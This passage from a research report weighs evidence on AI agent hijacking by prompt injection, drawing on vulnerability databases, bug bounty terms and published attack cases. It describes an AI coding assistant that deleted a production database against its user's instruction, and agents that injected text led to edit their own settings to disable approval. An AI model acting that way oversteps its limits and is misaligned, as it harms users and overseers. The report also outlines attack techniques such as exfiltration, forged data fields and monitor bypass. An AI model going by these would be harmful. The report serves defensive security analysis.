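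A reliable time series would require someone to choose a fixed list of agents and label every advisory for them by hand, using the same definition every year. Shifat and colleagues plan to cover a longer period and automate the labelling. Even then, the most recent data would lag behind the products. If agent vendors take as long to fix flaws as the vendors in the Zero Day Initiative sample, an advisory published in December describes a flaw reported around August or September, possibly in a model the vendor has since replaced.

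### What the databases leave out

Practitioners take prompt injection more seriously than the small number of records would suggest. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners put it first for the third year running in the latest edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. It would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

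On that view, the low count suggests that defences work, though they take considerable resources. But poor labelling would also produce a low count. EchoLeak's CVE record describes a command injection that discloses information, and someone sorting incidents by their result would file it under data exposure. OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second, and in that category the practitioners' ranking does match the recorded incidents. Some of those incidents may have begun with an injection that nobody recorded. The evidence for poor labelling is stronger, because Shifat and colleagues checked advisories, while OWASP does not measure how many attacks the defenders' work prevented.

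OWASP also publishes round-ups of AI security incidents, which include kinds of event that the databases exclude. OWASP (2025) gathers cases from online sources and direct reports, and mixes real exploits with researchers' findings. Its list for the second quarter of 2025 includes a voice scam in which criminals used deepfakes against banking systems. A CVE record identifies a flaw in a particular product, which such a scam may not involve. The round-up from OWASP (2026) for 1 January to 11 April 2026 is not meant to be exhaustive either. In later editions, OWASP selected six cases for the second quarter and gave CVE numbers for the third only "where available". Because the editors choose the cases, the length of each list does not show how common attacks are.

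The largest gap in this evidence is probably hosted services, which vendors can repair without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data omits flaws vendors never disclosed. All three studies drew their cases from open-source software, so none covers hosted assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many people use as agents.

Other hijackings have no single vendor or version to attach a record to. Suppose an agent from one company reads a hostile comment through a second company's connector, then sends out private data through a third company's email service. Each part may be working as designed, and the theft is possible only because a user connected them. Assigning the flaw to the model creates another problem, because one model may power hundreds of products, some of which give it no way to send data out.

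A component's author can also add malicious code deliberately. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to an outside service using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such links. Its author released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. The package contained no mistake for a vendor to correct, because the code did what its author intended.

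Vendors also decide what counts as a flaw, and they sometimes don't count a successful injection. The boundary is especially unclear when an agent does damage without an attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The case hardly fits a list of vulnerabilities because nobody had injected anything, but OWASP points out that the same permissions would have let an attacker cause the same damage through prompt injection.

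These gaps make it hard to tell from the databases whether flaws have moved to new surfaces. Many coding agents run on developers' own computers, where users may have to install a fix, so their vendors have a reason to publish an advisory. Cursor, for example, has a CVE record for a flaw that let attackers misuse commands the agent was allowed to run without asking, and OpenAI's Codex command-line agent has one for a flaw that let the agent's own output change the limits of its sandbox. A mail assistant with as many flaws might have no CVE records if its vendor fixed them all on its own servers.

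## Evidence from bug bounty programmes

Bug bounties fill some of the gaps in the databases, because vendors use them to collect reports of flaws in hosted assistants, which may never get a CVE record. They also put a price on each kind of flaw. But a programme pays only for reports within its stated scope, so a change of rules can raise or lower the number of reports while the products stay the same.

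### Which vendors accept reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner. Ninety-six of the vendors, or 36 per cent, had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40 per cent ran a bounty, and the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times, listing it as eligible in ten cases and excluded in four.

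The researchers also grouped the vendors by their attitude to AI reports, classing 46 as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive group consists of the 96 vendors without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports. A silent vendor may still act on a report. Cursor's policy does not mention AI, but the company has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code through its agent. But researchers who cannot tell whether a vendor will accept a report have less reason to look for flaws, so silent vendors' products may seem safer than they are.

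Policies were more likely to accept flaws described by the harm they cause than by the technique used. Flaws such as unauthorised access to data were in scope in 91 per cent of mentions, compared with 71 per cent for prompt injection and 27 per cent for jailbreaking. Researchers therefore have a reason to report a hijacking as a data leak, and a count of reports labelled "prompt injection" would miss hijackings reported that way.

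It is less clear when programmes first accepted reports of prompt injection. Piao and colleagues credit Asana, which makes project-management software, with the first policy to do so, but they date it variously to March and June 2020. Both dates look wrong, because Willison coined the term only in September 2022. Seven vendors changed their AI terms in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Thirteen of the changes in 2024 added AI flaws to a programme's scope. Because of this wider scope, reports would probably have risen over these years even if agents had become no easier to hijack.

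### The terms of four large programmes

The bug bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all require evidence of a security problem, and odd text from a model is not enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections among the issues that Google's AI programme excludes. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives Google's examples of qualifying flaws, which include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends the attacker a summary of the victim's email. The exclusion apparently covers only injections that do no more than change what the model writes.

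Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* rejects injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijackings under a safety bounty separate from its security bounty, and Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports the top payment. Anthropic excludes problems with a model's content and responses but accepts flaws in its code and infrastructure, so it is somewhat unclear whether a hijacking that involves both would qualify.

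| Programme | Hijackings that qualify | Proof demanded | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions and theft of sensitive data | A report the finder has verified, showing a clear threat | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Those that affect the security of other users | Steps that work on the latest version | $30,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Outside text that makes an agent do harm or leak the user's data | An attack that works at least half the time | $7,500 |
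| Anthropic | Those that exploit a flaw in code or infrastructure, such as a way past Claude Code's permission prompt | A working demonstration with steps to reproduce it | No maximum in the policy text |

OpenAI's 50 per cent rule excludes flukes, but it can also make progress look greater than it is. Suppose a new defence cuts an attack's success rate from 60 to 40 per cent. The attack would no longer qualify, but if each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends five hostile emails would still have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 99 per cent.

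Other rules hide flaws that a vendor already knows are common. Microsoft usually doesn't pay for types of flaw that it is already looking for a broad way to fix. Anthropic is working on a general fix for attacks that get past Claude Code's permission prompt, and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates in the meantime. A drop in paid reports during such a project wouldn't show whether the fix had worked.

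The programmes' terms have also changed often. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* gives Microsoft's original prices, and Google (2023) set out that company's first criteria for AI flaws. The main changes since then are:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | Microsoft starts a bounty for AI in Bing, paying $2,000 to $15,000 |
| 26 October 2023 | Google publishes its first criteria for AI flaws |
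| 11 April and 2 October 2024 | Microsoft redefines the products covered, first as Copilot and then as Copilot and Bing's generative search |
| 19 November 2024 | Microsoft raises its payments |
| 21 January 2025 | Microsoft adds new types of flaw |
| 6 February 2025 | Microsoft admits flaws of moderate severity and adds Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram |
| 16 May 2025 | Microsoft revises its payment table |
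| 16 September 2025 | Microsoft drops "model manipulation" as a type of flaw |
| 6 October 2025 | Google moves AI flaws into a programme of their own, with higher payments |
| 27 October 2025 | Microsoft adds Copilot Mode in its Edge browser |
| 17 February to 18 March 2026 | Microsoft runs a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 25 March 2026 | OpenAI starts its safety bounty |
| 7 May 2026 | Anthropic closes its unpaid reporting programme and sends all reports to its bounty |

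Several of these changes would make yearly report counts not comparable. Microsoft's 2025 reports include moderate flaws that it would have turned away in 2024. OpenAI previously excluded model security issues from its bounty because, it said, they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic's unpaid programme excluded adversarial testing of its models. Microsoft limited its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product affected by EchoLeak, to participants in a live hacking event, although it will consider reports about Copilot under other programmes.

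### Price as a measure of difficulty

If a vendor has to offer more for the same flaw, the flaw may have become harder to find. Top rewards have risen. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI flaws until October 2025, offered at most $13,337, while the top reward in its AI programme starts at $20,000. Microsoft's maximum has doubled since 2023.

But a price can also rise because a flaw does more harm. An injection that made a chatbot give a false answer in 2023 might make its successor send an email or change a file. Google's payments follow harm closely. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gmail, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data from it. Microsoft pays its $30,000 for code injection and one other conventional flaw. It pays no more than $8,000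 for flaws in its two categories specific to AI models, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure".

Buyers also compete for researchers' time. Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys flaws in other companies' agents, including OpenAI's Atlas browser. It offers $5,000 to $15,000 for an attack that makes an agent run unauthorised code or commands. OpenAI's safety bounty would pay at most $7,500 for hijacking the same browser. The flaw is equally hard to find whoever buys it, so difficulty alone can't explain both prices.

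Actual payments can be even less informative. Anthropic, for example, paid Aonan Guan $100. The Next Web reported that the company responded to his report by adding to its documentation. Anthropic's current policy pays $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change. If it applied the same rule to Guan, the sum reflected how Anthropic chose to respond, not how hard he had worked.

The best evidence on how reward sizes affect reports comes from Google's conventional bounties. In July 2024 the company raised some rewards by up to 200 per cent, having barely changed them since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the rise with the six months after it, using 957 distinct flaws reported by 487 researchers. Google received reports of about 13 more flaws a month, or roughly 37 per cent more, but the statistical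 tests did not establish that the higher rewards caused this increase. The effect on high-value flaws was clearer. Experienced researchers turned to them, and a few very productive newcomers joined.

A vendor can therefore get more reports of serious flaws by paying more, even if its products are no weaker. Payments can also fall without any change in the flaws. In spring 2026, as AI was making flaws easier to find, Google cut some payments for Android and Chrome (Security Affairs, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats the cut as a sign that a major buyer was adjusting to the lower cost of finding flaws.

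Separating the explanations would require three comparisons. Following a single harm, such as the theft of email from one assistant, would remove the effect of more powerful products. Tracking researchers across programmes would show whether a higher bounty had merely drawn them away from a rival. The third comparison would be of the number of valid reports of that one harm over time, with the same bounty and as many people looking. If reports still became scarcer, the likeliest cause would be that the flaws had become harder to find or rarer. Google's researchers could do part of this analysis for conventional flaws because they had internal records and could check two Google programmes whose bounties had not changed. None of the four AI programmes appears to publish enough for an outsider to do the same.

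### How many reports arrive

The most detailed public figures on AI flaws come from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms. It also sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is growing. In its *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, HackerOne put the rise in valid AI reports at 210 per cent and the rise in valid prompt injection reports at 540 per cent. Over the same period, the number of programmes that had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report grew by 270 per cent, to 1,121.

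Valid AI reports per programme fell by about 16 per cent, while valid prompt injection reports rose by about 73 per cent on the same measure. Wider scope alone therefore cannot explain the increase in prompt injection reports. Researchers may also have searched each programme more, since their interest in AI was growing. Total rewards for AI flaws rose by 339 per cent, and the average payment for a valid AI report rose by about 42 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for bounties of all kinds. More serious flaws, scarcer flaws or richer customers could each explain this larger rise.

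Growth may have stalled in the following year. According to HackerOne (2026), valid AI reports rose by 222 per cent over two years. If HackerOne used the same measure both times, the increase in the second year was only about 4 per cent. The 2026 report highlights growth in leaked system prompts (557 per cent), misinformation (455 per cent) and mishandled output (264 per cent). It gives no comparable headline figure for prompt injection, even though the previous year's increase would have put it near the top of that list.

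The plateau could mean that flaws are becoming rarer or harder to find, but HackerOne's figures suggest that researchers may have shifted their effort to conventional software. Reports of flaws in source code, which AI tools are good at finding, tripled in a year. Reports of leaked system prompts and misinformation are also poor evidence about hijacking, because both can occur without an agent doing anything for an attacker.

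HackerOne's totals for all kinds of flaw are also hard to reconcile. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told McKinsey that reports had risen by 76 per cent in a year and that the share that were valid had held steady (McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*). If so, valid reports should also have risen by 76 per cent, but the company's last two annual reports show an increase of only 9 per cent, from about 84,900 to 92,194. Sprague may have been describing a more recent period. Without figures for the same period, her claim is weak evidence that the surge consists of real flaws.

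Microsoft publishes totals for all its bounties combined. It paid for 1,469 eligible reports in the year to June 2025, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record 17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*, and for 2,531 in the following year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The number of eligible reports rose by 72 per cent, but the number of paid researchers also rose, from 344 to 562, so the average per researcher increased by only about 5 per cent. The average payment fell by nearly a third, from about $11,600 to $7,900, while the maximum Copilot bounty stayed at $30,000.

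ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of Microsoft's increase, more than 300 additional reports, to a policy that made many third-party and open-source components eligible. Without those reports, the rise would be closer to 50 per cent. The totals do not show how many reports were about agents.

Google's AI bounty figures show how much a single event can affect the totals. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only, AI-focused hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That October, Google said it had paid just over $430,000 for AI flaws to date. If that total includes Tokyo, one event accounts for most of it. A graph of Google's monthly payments would show a large spike in April 2025, but the spike would reveal almost nothing about how secure its products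 were that month.

### AI-written reports and duplicates

AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. The clearest record comes from cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that the share of cURL's security reports that proved valid fell from a long-term rate of about 15 per cent to 5 per cent in 2025, while submissions reached a record. At those rates, 300 reports contain about as many real flaws as 100 did before. The project stopped paying bounties in early 2026, but the number of reports did not fall.

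The reports then improved. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes and colleagues, 2026) says that by October 2026 cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was seeing few invented flaws but many accurate AI-assisted reports, often hundreds of lines long. Raw submission counts therefore exaggerated the number of flaws most in 2025. By late 2026 the bigger problem was the time needed to check reports that might well be right. A backlog can delay a valid report by months and so move it into a later period's count.

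Several programmes responded by limiting what they accept. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced in March that Firefox researchers must supply a simple, reproducible test case, and tightened the rules on novelty after a rise in duplicates. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new reports because of the influx of AI-assisted research. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 as the date Google stopped taking reports about its own open-source products. Anthropic closes AI-written reports that the sender has not validated. These limits mostly affect conventional software, but a similar limit on an agent programme would immediately lower its count of reports.

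The number of duplicate reports would be more useful than the number of submissions if vendors published it, because frequent rediscovery can be a sign that few flaws are left. But the duplicate label is unreliable. Under Anthropic's rules, several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty, and while the company is working on Claude Code's permission prompt, it may count a new injection path as a duplicate of one that works differently. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which AI rewords a known flaw so that it looks new. Anthropic's rules raise the duplicate rate and rewording lowers it, even though the number of flaws stays the same.

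The most useful figures would be the number of valid hijacking reports per hour of searching and the share of each month's valid reports that repeat an earlier injection path, but none of the four programmes appears to publish either. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* proposes that anyone running an AI-assisted search should report the severity of the findings, the hours spent assessing their impact and the engineering work behind the tools. Bounty programmes would find this harder because they rarely know how long outside researchers spend searching.

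Live hacking events avoid much of that difficulty because the organiser knows who took part, for how long and against which products. If Google repeated its Tokyo event with a group of similar size and skill, kept the 2025 list of products and payments, and published the valid reports grouped by injection path, comparing the two events would be a better test of progress than any yearly total now available.

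## Evidence from researchers' published cases: where the flaws are found

Unlike most bounty totals, researchers' own write-ups usually show which part of a product failed. They explain where the hostile text entered, what the agent did with it and how the effect left the system. This makes them the most direct evidence on whether flaws have moved to new attack surfaces. But researchers choose which products to test and which results to publish.

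### The Month of AI Bugs

The closest thing to a survey of agents is Month of AI Bugs, a series by one independent security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who published a report on AI products almost every day in August 2025. *Wrap Up*, the closing post on his blog Embrace the Red, lists 29 reports. Of these, 27 concern 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Cursor. The other two cover research agents in general and an experimental virus that spreads between coding agents. Five products account for more than half of the reports, with four on Windsurf and three each on Devin, Jules, Amp and Amazon Q.

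All 15 products in Rehberger's series had flaws, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because the series includes no products that resisted his attacks and doesn't explain how he chose which ones to test. The rate would be 100 per cent if he tested only these 15, but 30 per cent if he tested 50 and wrote up only the ones he broke. Twelve of the 15 are coding agents, but that may reflect which products he chose to test rather than where flaws are concentrated.

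The disclosure dates are misleading too. Rehberger had given many of the vendors 90 or 120 days to respond before he published in August 2025, so he must have found those flaws by the spring. A plot of disclosures by month would show a spike in August that had nothing to do with the products.

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 reports and found the same few mistakes across products. Several agents could leak data through the addresses of images they displayed, a trick researchers had already used against dozens of systems. Others could leak it through a browsing tool or through the lookups that find a website's address. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each had a list of approved domains that included parts of a cloud service where anyone could rent space. EchoLeak had also bypassed such a list, but through a different gap.

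In Amp and GitHub Copilot, the agent could edit its own settings file, so injected text could make it give itself new powers or switch off the rule that a person must approve each command. In the general pattern, which Rehberger calls the "AI Kill Chain", an injection misleads the agent, the agent misuses privileges that the attacker lacks, and its tools run without anyone's approval. Four of the 29 reports concern instructions written in characters that people cannot see but models can read. In Jules, this weakness came from the underlying model, Gemini, so one weakness in a model can lead to a separate report for every product built on it.

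These repetitions suggest that flaws in coding agents were easy to find in 2025. Rehberger reportedly spent $500 to test Devin, which, according to Willison, had no protection against injected commands. By contrast, Aim Security had needed three months to break Microsoft 365 Copilot. Rehberger also took over OpenHands, another coding agent, with an attack he had used against Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024. The old attack worked unchanged on the newer product, as one would expect if flaws were moving to new surfaces. Two parties independently found at least one of the flaws, in a server that connects agents to a computer's files, which is also consistent with the mistakes being obvious enough for many people to find.

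Neither the wrap-up nor Willison's review gives the number of flaws that vendors had fixed. The report titles describe three Amp flaws as fixed, and three more reports, on Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, have CVE numbers, which usually accompany a fix. Willison found that an "alarming number" of the others were still unfixed when the deadline passed. He thinks fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. Vendors cannot easily block an agent from running commands and fetching web pages when that is its purpose.

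Rehberger's later paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports a total of over two dozen previously unknown flaws, with vendor responses ranging from rapid fixes to none. He blames the designs more than individual bugs. Vendors relied on the model's own output as a security control, isolated the agent poorly from the rest of the machine and, in some products, gave users no chance to approve an action. He worries that insecure designs are becoming normal while vendors pass the responsibility to their users.

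### Longer chains of attack

The Month of AI Bugs covers one season, while *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. It divides attacks into seven stages, adapting a scheme that defenders use for conventional break-ins. An attack can skip stages. The table defines each stage and gives the number of cases that reached it, counted from the paper's case-by-case listing.

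| Stage | What the attacker achieves | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12) | 2025 (17) | January 2026 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input | 3 | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it was trained or told to refuse | 2 | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out which data and tools it can reach | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
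| Persistence | The text outlasts a single use, in the agent's memory or in material it may read again | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data or code that runs | 3 | 12 | 17 | 4 |

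No attack from 2023 reached four stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 13 of the 17 from 2025 and two of the four from January 2026. These cases add up to 22, which matches the total in Brodt and colleagues' table of stages. However, their abstract gives "at least" 21 and their introduction at least 15, which is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

Most of the increase in stages per attack came between 2023 and 2024, although the researchers describe it as steady. The average attack used 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.8 in 2024 and 3.9 in 2025, and the 2023 figure rests on three cases. The longest attack had five stages in both March 2024 and January 2026. With so few cases, the small rise after 2024 could easily be due to chance.

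Several details suggest that chains are longer because newer agents let an attacker do more after getting in, not because vendors' defences force attackers to take more steps. The extra length is therefore probably not a sign of progress.

Short attacks still work, which suggests that defences are not forcing attackers to use longer chains. Six of the 21 cases since the start of 2025 needed only two or three stages. In January 2026, researchers used three-stage attacks to take personnel data from Notion's assistant and files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. Bing Chat, Microsoft's early chat assistant, had also leaked data in three stages in 2023.

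Persistence and lateral movement were the stages that became common, and neither is a way around a defence. An attacker can plant a lasting instruction only if the agent has a memory or rereads old documents, and can spread only if the agent can reach other people or applications. The number of stages also depends little on protection, as Devin shows. The attack that made Devin open itself to the internet counts as four stages, the same as EchoLeak, although EchoLeak had to get past several barriers and the Devin attack faced none.

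The scoring also affects the result. An email or document that the agent might retrieve again counts as persistence, so an attack by email gets one more stage than the same attack through a web page. Without that rule, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17. The method also counts several bypasses within one stage only once, so it would miss much of the extra work that defences cause. EchoLeak's series of bypasses is better evidence of that work than its place in the table.

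Researchers' aims also affect how many stages their attacks reach. Five of the nine attacks that reached five stages came from either Rehberger or a group including Ben Nassi, who co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*. Two of those five were worms, designed to spread, and an attacker who wants one company's files has no reason to build anything so elaborate.

### Which surfaces still produce flaws

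The published cases are better for showing where flaws occur. The early cases in the next table come from Brodt and colleagues' list, and most of the recent ones come from *Prompt Injection*, The Hacker News' running archive of security reports.

| Surface | Early case | Recent case | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers and plug-ins | Bing Chat and GPT plug-ins, February 2023 | xAI's Grok, August 2026 | Oldest surface, still producing flaws |
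| Email and documents | Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2024 | Atlassian's Rovo, August 2026 | Added by 2024, still producing flaws |
| Stored memory | ChatGPT, September 2024 | False memories planted by email, July 2026 | Added in 2024, still producing flaws |
| MCP servers | Theft of conversations by a malicious server, April 2025 | Theft by instructions split into harmless-looking parts, August 2026 | Added in 2025, still producing flaws |
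| Coding agents | GitHub Copilot, June 2025 | AWS's Kiro, July 2026 | Prominent from 2025, still producing flaws |
| Code-hosting automation | Backdoor inserted by GitHub Copilot after it read an issue, August 2025 | Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Prominent from 2025, still producing flaws |
| Personal agents | Google Assistant, August 2025 | Meta Muse, November 2026 | Newest surface, too recent for a trend |

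Researchers have found flaws on new surfaces and still find them on all the old ones. The third reading, that flaws are moving, is therefore only partly right.

The surfaces in the table overlap because some are routes of attack and others are kinds of product. For example, the attack that planted false memories began with an email, and the Azure DevOps flaw was in an MCP server. Researchers can also keep finding flaws in a surface while particular products improve. Bing Chat and Grok belong to different companies, so a flaw in one doesn't show whether the other has become harder to attack.

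Browser and search assistants, the oldest surface, show a slight sign of decline. Brodt and colleagues place two of their three cases from 2023 in this category, four of the 12 from 2024, and only two of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026, so the number fell in the last period as well as the share. Coding assistants went from none in the first two years to seven in the last period, and workplace assistants from none to two to six. But researchers may have lost interest in chatbots once coding agents appeared, and the list is incomplete. It leaves out the ChatGPT flaw that opened Rehberger's August series.

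Rovo, which answers questions about a company's projects and internal documents, shows that one product can have several injection paths. Two security firms independently made it collect internal data and send it to an outside server. PromptArmor hid the instructions in an uploaded file, while Varonis put them in a link that the victim had to click. According to The Hacker News, only one of the two paths is confirmed closed. Although both attacks had the same outcome, they count as two flaws by injection path, because a fix for the link would not block instructions hidden in a file.

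An agent's memory can undermine defences that track where each piece of text came from and stop untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent saves a malicious rule from a stranger's document to its memory, the rule may return in a later session as trusted guidance. The paper's example is an assistant that reads untrusted documents and keeps a long-term memory, as in a documented attack that poisoned Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. A defence that works for email can therefore leave the same product open to attack through memory, a feature the vendor may have added later.

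Code-hosting automation turns an existing product into a new attack surface. A coding agent on a developer's computer normally waits for a request. With an integration such as the Claude Code GitHub Action, a team can have the agent start automatically when someone opens an issue or proposes a code change. The agent reads the same kind of text as before, but possibly with nobody watching. On a public project, the text may come from a stranger, while the agent may have access to the project's secret keys. Microsoft's threat intelligence team and Aonan Guan found credential leaks in this setting.

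The Azure DevOps case shows how a vendor that already has a defence can fail to apply it everywhere as it extends a product. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for managing software projects, and its official MCP server lets an agent work there with the user's permissions. Microsoft had given some of the server's tools a guardrail against injections, but not the tool that returns descriptions of proposed code changes. Manifold Security found that an invisible comment in such a description could send a reviewer's agent into projects that the attacker had no right to see.

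### Meta Muse

The most recent case in the table is also the hardest to classify. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that works through its user's online accounts and can make purchases, on 8 September 2026. Two weeks later, Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (2026) reported an unpatched flaw. In October, critics found that the web addresses of shared chats revealed the chats' topics. On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec showed that one malicious web page could take a user's private conversations and stored memories without triggering an approval prompt. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reported that the attack could then take over the user's cloud machine.

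Muse has many of the protections that security engineers recommend. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. A container (a closed-off area for one program) inside that machine separates the agent from the user's stored passwords and from Sentinel, a monitor that checks everything the agent sends out. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how NebuSec combined three flaws to get past these protections. A fault in the browser that Muse uses for jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs let a web page run code inside the container. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests, so chats and memories could leave without the user's approval. A fault in Linux, the operating system, then let the researchers out of the container and gave them full control of the virtual machine, including the passwords and Sentinel.

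The attack reached only that one user's machine. NebuSec tested it only in a laboratory and says that Meta's team has fixed all three flaws. Two days after publication, Meta had not publicly confirmed this.

The page attacked the browser directly, without misleading the model, so the case falls outside the definition of agent hijacking used here, which requires a prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues would leave it out of their listing for the same reason. A better-trained model would not have prevented the attack. But a user who loses private conversations is unlikely to care whether the model or the browser failed, and the browser was exposed to the page only because Muse reads web pages on the user's behalf.

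The case is mixed evidence of progress. Stealing the conversations took two flaws and reaching the passwords took a third, whereas Devin ran a stranger's commands with no safeguard to stop it. That is a real improvement in design between a coding agent of 2025 and a personal agent of 2026. But all three flaws were in conventional software, where AI tools have already made searching for flaws take much less effort, so a chain of three may no longer take an attacker three times as much work as one.

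### False data instead of false instructions

Most defences against prompt injection look for commands that appear where they shouldn't. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes agent data injection, an attack that contains no command. The attacker supplies false facts, and the agent carries on with the user's task but gets it wrong in a way that suits the attacker.

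The attack works because agents receive trusted and untrusted information in the same block of text. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. Punctuation and labels mark where each field begins and ends. An attacker can imitate this formatting in the body so that the model mistakes part of it for a second email from someone the user trusts. Ordinary software reads such data with a parser, a program that follows exact rules and would treat the imitation as part of the body. A language model relies on how the text looks, and Choi and colleagues found that it often accepts markers that no parser would.

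They express the difference from ordinary injection in a formula. Suppose the model receives instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U, and the attacker adds text A to the untrusted part. A successful instruction injection has almost the same effect as adding A to the instructions:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, the effect is almost the same as adding A to the trusted data:

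model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

A defence that keeps untrusted text out of I prevents the first but has no effect on the second.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions on commercial products. In the first, a shopper asks a web agent to summarise product reviews. The agent refers to each button on the page by a number, and one of the reviews contains a fake button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tries to open more reviews, it makes a purchase instead. This attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.

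The other two versions worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, a developer tells the agent to apply only the fix recommended by a project's maintainer. A stranger's comment imitates one from the maintainer, and the agent runs the command it contains. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contains a forged record of a review. The agent concludes that it has already checked the code and merges the malicious change.

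Asking the user for approval did not reliably help. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but did not say what it would click. The coding agents gave reasons for their requests, but those reasons rested on the forged information, so the requests looked sensible. A developer could catch the false review by checking the code by hand, which was the agent's job.

The researchers also tested the attack in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents, using GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Without added defences, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and data injections 49.1 per cent. A filter trained to recognise injections flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 data injections. A second kind of defence uses another model to check whether the agent's actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections because the agent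 was still doing what the user had asked. It flagged the other 14 and correctly identified the cause of one.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates how weak current agents are. The 935 ordinary attacks already existed when OpenAI trained the model, while the researchers had just designed the 108 data attacks. New attacks usually succeed more often than old ones, which fits Ye and colleagues' conclusion that defences depend on attacks resembling known ones. Some of the gap may therefore close quickly once vendors train against the new form. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

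Two defences that do not rely on resemblance did better. Attaching an unpredictable code, which attackers cannot forge, to each field name cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7 per cent and barely reduced the agent's ability to do its work. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a total. The strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of every piece of data, stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5 per cent.

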